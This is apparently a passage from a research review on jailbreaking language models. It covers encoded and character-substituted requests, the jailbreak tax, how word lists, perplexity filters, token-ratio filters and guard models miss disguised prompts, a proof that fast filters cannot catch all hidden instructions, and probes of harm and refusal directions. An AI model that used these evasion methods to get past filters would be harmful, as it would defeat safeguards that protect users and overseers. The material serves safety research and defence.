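where each μ is the average of one cluster and the double bars denote distance. A positive τ means that the input lies closer to the safe cluster. Familiar unsafe inputs usually had a negative τ, but unsafe inputs with an omitted token were much more like the safe ones. This comparison included only inputs that had got past the safety training.

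Jain and colleagues traced the separation to a small change in the feed-forward weights. If W is the set of weights before safety training and ΔW is the change, the layer turns an incoming vector x into

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

For safe inputs, the second term was close to zero, so the layer worked much as it had before safety training. For familiar unsafe inputs, the term was larger and moved the activations in directions that the original weights hardly used. For successful jailbreaks, it was small again, so the models carried out the instructions almost as if they had never had safety training. Increasing ΔW beyond its trained strength made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs, which supports the idea that ΔW causes refusals.

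These models had only about three million parameters. An omitted token is also more like a foreign synonym than a Base64 string, because the model does not have to decode it. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters for ordinary safe and unsafe requests in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the results for omitted tokens come only from the miniature language.

By contrast, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 Base64 requests when it could reply in plain text. Either its safety training carried over to unfamiliar formats much better, or OpenAI had included some encoded requests in that training. The small models, whose training data researchers know exactly, show that mismatched generalization can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in large models.

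### When the model cannot give a useful answer

An encoding gets someone a harmful answer only if the model can read it. ROT13 reduced GPT-4's refusals from 94% to 22%, but GPT-4 answered only 16% of the requests, and most of its other replies were unclear. Counting every reply except refusals as a success would have raised GPT-4's success rate from 16% to 78% and Claude's from 3% to 94%.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that evaluations often made this mistake. Five people rated replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and the paper compared the resulting 1,361 scores with those from automated methods. One method, searching for stock refusal phrases, overestimated the average score by 0.48. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the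 same order and −1 the reverse.

Souly and colleagues proposed a score that takes the quality of a reply into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A language model judges whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. Refusals score 0, as do cooperative replies with nothing specific or convincing in them. On average, this score was within about 0.01 of the human ratings.

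Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness. In one, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the altered requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer in any case, so a lower score meant a worse answer. In the other, they applied the same methods to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that most reduced refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers. From reading replies, the researchers also had the impression that unusual encodings were especially likely to make answers worse.

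The link between fewer refusals and worse answers may be partly an effect of the scoring. To measure how much a jailbreak reduced refusals, the researchers searched for stock refusal phrases, a method they had just found unreliable. A confused model may not use those phrases, so a jailbreak that only confuses models could appear to make them comply more often. The drop in quality scores does not have this problem, because the researchers measured quality separately.

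### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. Accuracy under the jailbreak counts only replies that are not refusals. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. Because it is hard to check whether harmful instructions would work, the tests mostly used mathematics and biology questions with known answers, which the models had been trained or instructed to refuse. Of the eight jailbreaks tested, some barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%.

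None of the eight used Base64 or a cipher. The nearest equivalent was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%. The drop was similar for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude models when they applied the 28 jailbreaks mentioned earlier to harmless multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions and one of the five sets they used. The last column is the average tax over all five sets, calculated from the published accuracies.

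| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Better decoding accounts for much of the improvement. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Base64, Morse code and look-alike characters hardly affected the stronger models, although a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them.

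This may also explain the disagreement with the Llama results. The largest losses there came from methods in which another language model rewrote the prompt, which may have removed information from the question or added distractions. A cipher preserves the whole question for a model that can decode it perfectly. The studies also used different model families and questions, which could explain the disagreement instead.

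Across all the question sets, jailbreaks that added more tokens generally caused larger losses, while the unusualness of the text made no clear difference. Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning came from questions about long laboratory procedures, where the tax was 24.5%, compared with an average of 3.5% on the other four sets. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a laboratory question. A capable model may therefore lose almost nothing on a short Base64 question but much more on a long document in an elaborate cipher.

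These figures probably understate how often decoding failed. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. In five of the ten, the model saw the answer choices in plain text after working on the encoded question, so even if it had understood little, it could still make a good guess, which it couldn't do with a request for detailed instructions.

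The jailbreaks also reduced performance more on longer tasks. When a version of Opus 4.6 carried out multi-step biology research tasks, nine of the jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8 to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. ROT13 was the exception, while Morse code reduced the score by 60.7%. Zhu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the model often returned to plain text.

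GPT-3.5's inability to read Base64 protected it in 2023, but the strongest models can now read Base64 almost as well as plain text. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a model's inability to read encoded text when they argue that it is safe. The strongest models need refusals or filters to protect against Base64 requests.

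## Character substitution and input filters

Character substitution changes only some of a text's characters, whereas Base64 converts the whole text into a standard code. A reader may not notice the substitutions, but to a computer the result is a different string, which affects both the tokens a model receives and the filters that check a request beforehand.

### Three ways to alter a word

The Unicode standard gives each character a number, called its code point. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and a Cyrillic letter that looks the same is U+0430. The table shows three ways of altering "Paris". Tokenizers differ, so the last column gives only a likely division into tokens.

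| Change | What a reader sees | What differs | Likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Nothing | Paris |
| Look-alike letter | Paris | The "a" is Cyrillic | P + Cyrillic a + ris |
| Digit for a letter | P4ris | "4" replaces "a" | P + 4 + ris |
| Invisible character | Paris | A zero-width space follows "Par" | Par + invisible character + is |

The extra tokens come from byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary. Starting from single bytes, the procedure repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text. A common word such as "Paris" eventually becomes one piece. A foreign character in the middle of the word blocks those merges, so the word stays in fragments. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) shows this effect with invisible characters, which become tokens of their own and shift the boundaries around them.

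People recognize a look-alike letter by its shape. A model that receives only text doesn't receive the shapes, so it must either have learned from its training data that the Cyrillic letter sometimes stands for "a" or work out the word from the other pieces.

### Reading symbols that mean nothing to people

Some models can read text in which every letter has been replaced by an obscure symbol. Erziev (2025) tested this in *À la recherche du sens perdu* with the harmless instruction "say abracadabra", written in up to 4,342 sets of Unicode characters. GPT-4o understood the version written in Byzantine musical symbols. Each of 14 models received the disguised instruction first alone and then with the word "decipher" in front. A reply counted as a success if it contained a word fewer than four single-character edits away from "abracadabra".

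Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these early-2025 models, understood 301 of the 4,342 versions (7%) without help and 1,299 (30%) with the hint. GPT-4o understood about 1% of the 1,416 versions it received, and two of the small models understood none. Models from the same family often understood different versions.

Erziev's explanation depends on how computers store rare characters. An English letter takes one byte, while most of these symbols take three or four. Erziev chose each symbol so that the last eight bits of its code matched the code of the letter it replaced. Lowercase letters have codes from 97 to 122, which all start with 01 when written in eight bits. When the symbol is stored, those two bits go in an earlier byte and the other six go in the last byte. The disguised letters therefore share the same opening bytes and differ only in the last byte.

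A tokenizer that splits rare characters into bytes would turn such a message into constant filler alternating with informative pieces. The model could ignore the filler and treat the rest as a simple substitution cipher. Erziev calls this explanation "pure speculation", partly because some companies keep their tokenizers secret, but one result supports it. When Erziev put the letter's bits at the start of each symbol, which spreads them over two bytes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood only 0.9% of the versions. With the original arrangement, it had understood 8% of the three-byte versions even without a hint.

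The test was fairly easy, because "abracadabra" has such a distinctive pattern of repeated letters that a model might recognize it without decoding every symbol. Understanding a long request would take more decoding. The result still matters for filters, because a developer can check for Base64 and the well-known ciphers but can't list in advance every set of symbols that a model can read.

### How small models handle disguised requests

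Disguising a request can make it harder for both the filter and the main model to understand. Maddula (2026) measured this in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, using 300 harmful requests and five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model judged most of the replies, and the table leaves out the few it could not classify.

| Disguise | Harmful answer | Safe reply | Request misunderstood |
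|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

None of these disguises made harmful answers more common overall. However, one model, Mistral 7B, gave 85% of all the harmful answers, and it had already answered 91% of the plain requests, which left little room for a disguise to raise its rate. Digits prevented harmful answers mostly by confusing the models. When the 343 plain requests that had received harmful answers were written with digits, 242 were misunderstood and only 67 received a safe reply. Mistral, for example, read "573p-by-573p", meaning "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image. Digits may cause more confusion than look-alike letters because they already have a meaning.

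The figures are less precise than they look because the disguised versions also contained emojis or extra words, and the judge classified more replies to the digit and Base64 versions as misunderstandings than a human checker did.

The instructions around a disguised request can affect refusals more than the disguise itself. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike letters, but they had also told the model that the text was encoded. When they put the same instructions around plain text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, up from 10% without the instructions. The instructions made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 11% of harmless requests without them and 12% with them. It refused 33% when the letters were changed too.

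### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest input filter blocks any request that contains a word on a list. It looks for exact matches, so blocking "Paris" does not block "P4ris" or a version with a Cyrillic letter. Adding every variant to the list is impractical. If each of the five letters had only four look-alikes, the word would have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible spellings. Some letters have far more look-alikes; *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) describes an experiment that drew on over 20 replacements for "e".

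Word lists also block harmless text. A filter that looks for the letters "paris" anywhere would stop every request containing the word "comparison".

A small trained classifier can generalize beyond exact words, but only to forms that resemble its training data. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect AI-written text. It detected every sample in the original spelling. When look-alike characters replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, it missed 13% of the samples, and at 20% it missed 41%. Replacing more than 20% made no further difference. The same classifier performed well on paraphrases. Detecting AI-written text is different from judging harm, but a safety classifier that works on the same kind of tokens could have the same weakness.

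### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is and blocks it if the result is too high. A language model, usually a small one, assigns each token a probability p given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary sentences score low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it. Base64 scores high, but harmless text can too if it contains rare names, has an unusual style or is in a language that the small model predicts poorly.

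*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on 1,879 unsafe prompts, ten jailbreak versions of each, and 2,000 safe prompts. The filter flagged 28.7% of the jailbreaks and 26.8% of the safe prompts, but only 15.9% of the plain unsafe ones. Its threshold was meant to keep false alarms within 1%. That threshold may have suited longer texts better, since the opening words of any text are hard to predict and make up much of a short prompt. Many of the jailbreaks were also written in ordinary English, which a perplexity filter is not designed to flag.

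### Counting characters per token

A cheaper filter uses the tokenizer alone. Common words get one token each, whereas disguised words break into fragments, so disguised text has fewer characters per token:

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage. GPT-4o's tokenizer divides the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a letter-shift cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

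The calculation also works for a short question. "Where is Paris located?" has 23 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and five tokens if each word and the question mark takes one, so it has 4.6 characters per token. GPT-4o's tokenizer never combines letters and digits in one token, so "Wh3re is P4ris loc4ted?" needs at least 11 tokens, and its ratio is at most 23/11, or about 2.1. Zychlinski and Kainan's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter would let the first version through and flag the second.

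They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, each in its original form and in five disguised forms: binary code, Base64, a letter-shift cipher, reversed text and digits substituted for letters. With the best threshold for each of four tokenizers (between 2.69 and 2.92), the filter correctly classified 99.7 to 99.9% of all prompts. It worked even on texts of about three tokens. Perplexity scores from three small models did not clearly separate the original prompts from the disguised ones.

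Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This probably made little difference, given so many prompts and only a single number to set. They work for JFrog, which sells software-security products, but they published the data and the code that generates it, so others can check the result.

The paper does not report a separate false-alarm rate. Even if every error were a false alarm, the filter would have wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the ordinary prompts. That could still be a problem in practice, where disguised prompts are much rarer than in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 were disguised and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for each disguised prompt.

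Program code could cause many more false positives, but the paper does not test it separately. The harmless line "for i in x: y += i*2" has 20 characters and about ten tokens, or about 2.0 characters per token, which is below all four thresholds. Developers also paste Base64 strings and error logs into chatbots for legitimate reasons.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter can't reliably distinguish it from disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add the older GPT-2 tokenizer, which was trained mostly on English and often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Each fragment, when decoded separately, yields at least one meaningless character, so the decoded pieces contain more characters in total than the original text. For ordinary English, the two totals are equal. Comparing them identifies text in other scripts, but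 would not help with a language such as Swahili, which uses Latin letters and probably has fewer characters per token than English. The paper doesn't cover disguised text in Chinese or Arabic, or look-alike letters and invisible characters in English.

A disguised phrase in a long, ordinary prompt can also have little effect on the average ratio, so Zychlinski and Kainan calculate the ratio over a sliding window of a few tokens. Shorter windows probably cause more false alarms, because a single rare name or number can lower the ratio.

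### Rewording looks normal

A filter of this kind can catch encodings and odd spelling, but not a change of grammatical form. "Tell me where Paris is located." has 31 characters and about seven tokens, which gives 4.4 characters per token, nearly the same ratio as the original question. Scrambled letters are a borderline case. If each misspelled word in "Wehre is Prais lcoated?" splits into two tokens, the sentence has eight tokens and a ratio of 2.88, just below GPT-4o's threshold.

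Perplexity filters have the same limitation. The grammatical variants that Klerings and colleagues tested were correct English, so they should score about the same as other ordinary sentences. A word list might still work, since rewording keeps most of the nouns, but it would also block harmless questions about the same subject. Only a filter based on meaning could reliably separate harmful conditionals from harmless ones.

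### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to judge whether a request is safe. Meta's Llama Guard is one of the best known. Yang and colleagues found that its 8-billion-parameter version caught 81.6% of unsafe prompts in plain English but only 2.6% in Base64, 4.8% in a letter-shift cipher and 32.7% in Zulu. It wrongly flagged 0.13% of the safe prompts, all of which were in plain English.

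The Base64 result probably reflects a failure to read the encoding, since Maddula's small models misunderstood most of the Base64 requests. The result fits Wei and colleagues' warning about filters less capable than the model they protect.

More capable models have trouble too, at least in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified Chinese posts before and after changing the shapes of some characters. One method splits a character into its visible parts, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other builds it from similar-looking symbols in other scripts. People shown the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

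After the changes, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others. Only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original posts stayed right. But overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. The disguise seems to have made the models' judgments less consistent rather than simply more lenient.

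Changing the words that made a post harmful hurt the models' performance more than changing the words around them, and changing both hurt it most. Warning the models about disguised characters hardly helped. When the disguise used symbols from other scripts, the warning raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6%.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write down the text as it appeared and the message it was meant to convey, which let them find the earliest mistake in each answer. Some models misread the characters, some read them but did not recover the message, and others recovered the message but misjudged it. Misjudgment was the first mistake in roughly 27 to 39% of answers, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the earlier steps. The disguise did not cause all of these misjudgments, because the models agreed with the reference labels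 only about 65% of the time on original posts in a smaller, balanced set. Human annotators also often disagreed about the labels.

Wang and colleagues advise against filters that block any unusual-looking text, though such filters could avoid most of these misses. People also mix scripts, write in dialect and use creative typography for harmless reasons.

The closest recent evidence on rewording concerns guards for AI agents, which check each action before the agent carries it out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 proposed actions and changed only the user's request that preceded them. They tried six English rewordings, including one with typing errors, and translations into five languages. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they altered only the spacing.

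English rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model used as a guard. Four guards built specifically for agents were more sensitive: on average, English rewording changed 1.3 to 3.5% of their verdicts, and translation changed 2.9 to 7.7%. Translating one long instruction into Turkish raised the share of subsequent actions blocked by a guard called TS-Guard from 12% to 92%.

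These results don't show that guards recognize a harmful request in every grammatical form. The experiment tested whether a guard's verdict on an action stayed the same when the user's request was rewritten, and guards are designed to trust that request. A guard can also be consistent because the request doesn't affect its verdicts. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work for the security company Kontext, removed the request. A direct test would give guard models harmful and harmless requests in the forms that Klerings and colleagues used.

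### A theoretical limit on filtering

Better training could correct many of these failures, but a fast filter may never be complete. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A standard version asks for

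r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known practical way to get the answer is to square r again and again, t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 has a shortcut. Powers of 2 then repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, so the exponent 2⁵ = 32 can be reduced to 12, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

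In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful instruction using the solution to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted text look like random digits. A text generator normally makes random choices as it writes a prompt, and the sender replaces those choices with the digits to produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

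The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible but nobody has proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter is much faster than the model and lacks full access to its internal workings. Ball and colleagues argue that a slower filter would make little sense because a developer could use it as the main model. This argument is less convincing for a company willing to pay for the extra computation in its riskiest uses.

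The main limit of the proof is that it relies on a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that first seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. Their conclusion that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle goes further than the theorem, which rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model. The theorem does not show that any existing model can carry out these steps, or how many Base64 or reworded requests a good filter would miss.

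It also does not apply to a check that reads the model's own activations. Such a check can use the processing the model has already done to understand the request, so it does not have to decode the text itself.

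## What the model registers internally when a disguised request succeeds

A model that answers a disguised harmful request has either failed to register the harm or registered it and answered anyway. Training has to teach the model to recognize harm in more forms in the first case, and to refuse when it recognizes harm in the second. Researchers distinguish the two cases by measuring signs of harm and signs of refusal separately in the model's activations.

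### Reading two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the signals for harmfulness and refusal appear at different tokens. Chat software adds markers after the user's text to show that the user's turn has ended. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last of these markers. The model has received the whole instruction by either point, but it sometimes stopped refusing a prompt when the markers were missing, which suggested that the refusal forms at the markers.

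They began with instructions that the models handled correctly, refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones. At each position, the activations for these two groups formed separate clusters. The researchers then checked which cluster the models' mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered tended to lie near other harmful requests. At the last marker, they tended to lie near other requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused tended to lie near other harmless requests at the first position and near other refused requests at the second. The earlier position therefore mainly reflects what the request contains, and the later one mainly reflects whether the model is about to answer or refuse.

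The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction comes from a later token. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, an angle of about 84 degrees, so a request can score high on one and low on the other.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. A probe could identify a request's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% of the time at layer 11, so the middle layers had removed much of the surface form. The harm signal was strongest at layer 9, where the averages for harmful and harmless requests were just under one standard deviation apart. This signal is weak, since the best cut-off would classify only about 68% of requests correctly if both groups followed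 bell curves of equal width. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal at every layer and grew large only in the late layers. A model with this structure could register harm in several languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

### What steering each direction does

Adding either direction to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

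| Instruction | Answer without steering | After steering harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the direction made the model answer "Certainly" about a cake, whereas a direction that only produced refusals would have pushed it towards "No".

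The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. The model might have given that answer whether or not its judgment had changed. The refusal direction also produced "No" with harmful instructions, which in this test means the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction triggers words that express refusal and does not change how the model judges the request. Using two neutral answers, such as "red" and "blue", would test more directly whether that judgment changes.

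The refusal signal was low overall in jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal remained strong for some kinds. In those cases, the model had apparently registered the harm and answered anyway.

### Latent Guard

If the harm signal survives, a developer can use it as a filter. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

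The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on three kinds of successful jailbreak: persuasion, prompt templates and suffixes found by automated search. Latent Guard performed about as well overall and sometimes better. The largest advantage they highlighted was on persuasion prompts given to Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%. The comparison did not include Base64 or scrambled text, so it does not show whether Latent Guard would do better on those encodings, which Llama Guard mostly misses.

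Latent Guard also kept working after further training had made a model accept harmful instructions. That training changed the model's behaviour but left the harm signal mostly intact, which is further evidence that the two are separate.

### Three kinds of successful jailbreak

Chua and colleagues used the same two positions to ask which signal a successful jailbreak weakens. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For a given layer and token position, the direction is

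v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where the double bars denote length. Suppose, with invented activations of only two numbers, that the averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (2, 1) would score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along this direction. The harmful average scores 4.8 and the harmless average −0.2, so the new request would lie a little under halfway between them.

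They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak. One asked the model to adopt a persona, another reworded the request to sound innocent, and the third disguised it as a programming task. The table shows the pattern in layer 27 of Llama's 32 layers.

| Request | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
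| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Absent | Absent | Absent |

By this measure, Llama registered the harm in a request that used a persona, but not in one that was reworded or disguised with code. Both explanations for a failed refusal may therefore be right, but for different jailbreaks.

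The rewording result is surprising because the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway. Chua and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, which does not fit this case. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal. Adding enough of the refusal direction can make a model refuse, but the amount that occurs naturally may not be enough.

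The split was less clear in Qwen, where persona framing and rewording both left moderate to high levels of each signal. The difference between persona framing and rewording may therefore be specific to Llama. Requests disguised as code looked much like harmless ones in both models.

These measurements also leave the cause uncertain. They cover only jailbreaks that worked, so they do not show whether failed attempts of the same kind had stronger signals. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, which consists mostly of short commands, and the harmless ones came from UltraChat. The harmfulness direction could therefore partly reflect AdvBench's style. In Llama, reworded requests scored even lower for harm than ordinary harmless prompts in nearly all layers. Chua and colleagues suggest that the reworded requests resembled educational or safety-minded text, but their lack of AdvBench's typical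 phrasing could also have contributed.

### Harm signals during the answer

A model keeps processing text as it writes, so it may detect harm in its own answer that it missed in the prompt. To test this, Chua and colleagues computed two new directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, one from the difference between harmful and harmless replies and the other from the difference between refusals and harmful replies. They obtained the harmful replies by removing the refusal direction, which makes the model comply.

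The harm signal returned strongly for persona framing and rewording. It was weaker for the code disguise, but still distinguishable from the signal in harmless replies. A reply to a reworded request may state plainly what the request only implied, whereas a reply to one disguised as code may keep the disguise. For each kind of request, the researchers measured the signal at the token position where it peaked, so it would be weaker at a typical position.

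The refusal signal also rose during these replies, even though the model was complying. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal that came too late to change the answer. In Qwen, though, the reply directions for harm and refusal had a cosine of 0.69 in layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. A strong harm signal in Qwen would therefore raise the refusal signal too, even without a separate tendency to refuse.

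### Why a change of grammar may be different

Chua and colleagues found that rewording suppressed the harm signal in Llama, yet Klerings and colleagues found that their probe detected harm about equally well in eight grammatical forms. The two results may reflect different failures. Changing "Explain how to bake bread" to "How do people bake bread?" keeps the main words and most of the meaning. The rewording that Chua and colleagues tested replaces an openly harmful request with one that sounds innocent. If Klerings and colleagues are right that grammar mainly affects refusal, their conditionals and questions should produce the same pattern as persona framing, with the harm signal present and the refusal signal weak.

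The probes also measure different things. Klerings and colleagues averaged the activations over every token of the prompt and then averaged the scores over all layers, so an alarming noun contributes wherever it appears. Chua and colleagues read the harm signal at one token, where the model must have combined the words into some overall impression. A model could represent a dangerous object clearly at the word that names it but carry little of that information to the end of the instruction, in which case only the first probe would detect harm.

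A probe's accuracy can also stay the same when the strength of the signal changes. In the grammar study, a request's score could fall from 0.08 to 0.02 without affecting the probe's accuracy, because both scores are above its cut-off of zero. Chua and colleagues report the strength itself, which would show the drop. They also looked only at successful jailbreaks, whereas the grammar study did not.

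Neither study made a direct comparison, which would measure the harmfulness and refusal directions for all eight grammatical forms in one model and separate the requests the model answered from those it refused.

### Whether one jailbreak's signature predicts another's

If jailbreaks succeed in different ways, a probe trained on some kinds may not work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 jailbreak methods, including replacing letters with digits, to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting prompts to five open models. Their probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. Because all the requests were harmful, detecting harm was not enough to make this prediction.

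The probes did well on methods they had seen in training, with accuracy above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for a Mistral model with little safety training did consistently better.

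A probe can do worse than guessing if a feature that accompanies success in one method accompanies failure in another. That fits the different patterns Chua and colleagues found for persona framing, rewording and code. A simpler explanation is that some methods succeeded far more often than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median success rate was 4% and the maximum was 40%. A probe could score well by learning to recognize the most successful methods, which would not help with a new one.

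Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations while the models were answering. Probes that could learn curved boundaries had larger and more reliable effects on compliance than those limited to a single direction. The directions that Zhao, Chua and their colleagues measured may therefore miss part of what determines whether a jailbreak works.

### Direct tests on Base64 and ciphers

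No published study appears to have measured the harmfulness and refusal directions on Base64 or scrambled requests. A few studies have used other probes on encoded text, but most lack an important control.

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined nine kinds of jailbreak, including Base64, in five open models. They subtracted the activations of harmless prompts from those of jailbreak prompts, found the main direction of the differences, and listed the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched it. For plain harmful requests to Mistral-7B, the words included "caution" and "warning". For Base64, they were "decode", "base", "received" and "unfortunately". The researchers concluded that models recognize the harm in jailbreak prompts. But of the Base64 words, only "unfortunately" is associated with refusal, while "decode" and "base" describe the format. The harmless prompts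 were in plain text, so the comparison did not separate the effect of harm from that of encoding.

The same problem affects their detector, which could have reached its 92 to 100% accuracy on Base64 by flagging anything encoded. The researchers did control for the disguise in one persona-based jailbreak, by putting harmless content into 850 of the prompts. The harm detector still fired on about 81% of these in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, so in those models it was responding largely to the disguise. In the other three models, it fired on fewer than 10%.

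*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports over 99% detection of harmful requests by probes on models that had learned to read various ciphers, including ciphers left out of the probes' training. The encoded test requests were all harmful, and the harmless requests went to other versions of the model. The researchers also found at least 100 perpendicular directions that each perfectly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. They took this as evidence that harm occupies many directions, so a probe using only one could miss some of it. But encoded text differs from plain text in many ways, and that alone might explain the result.

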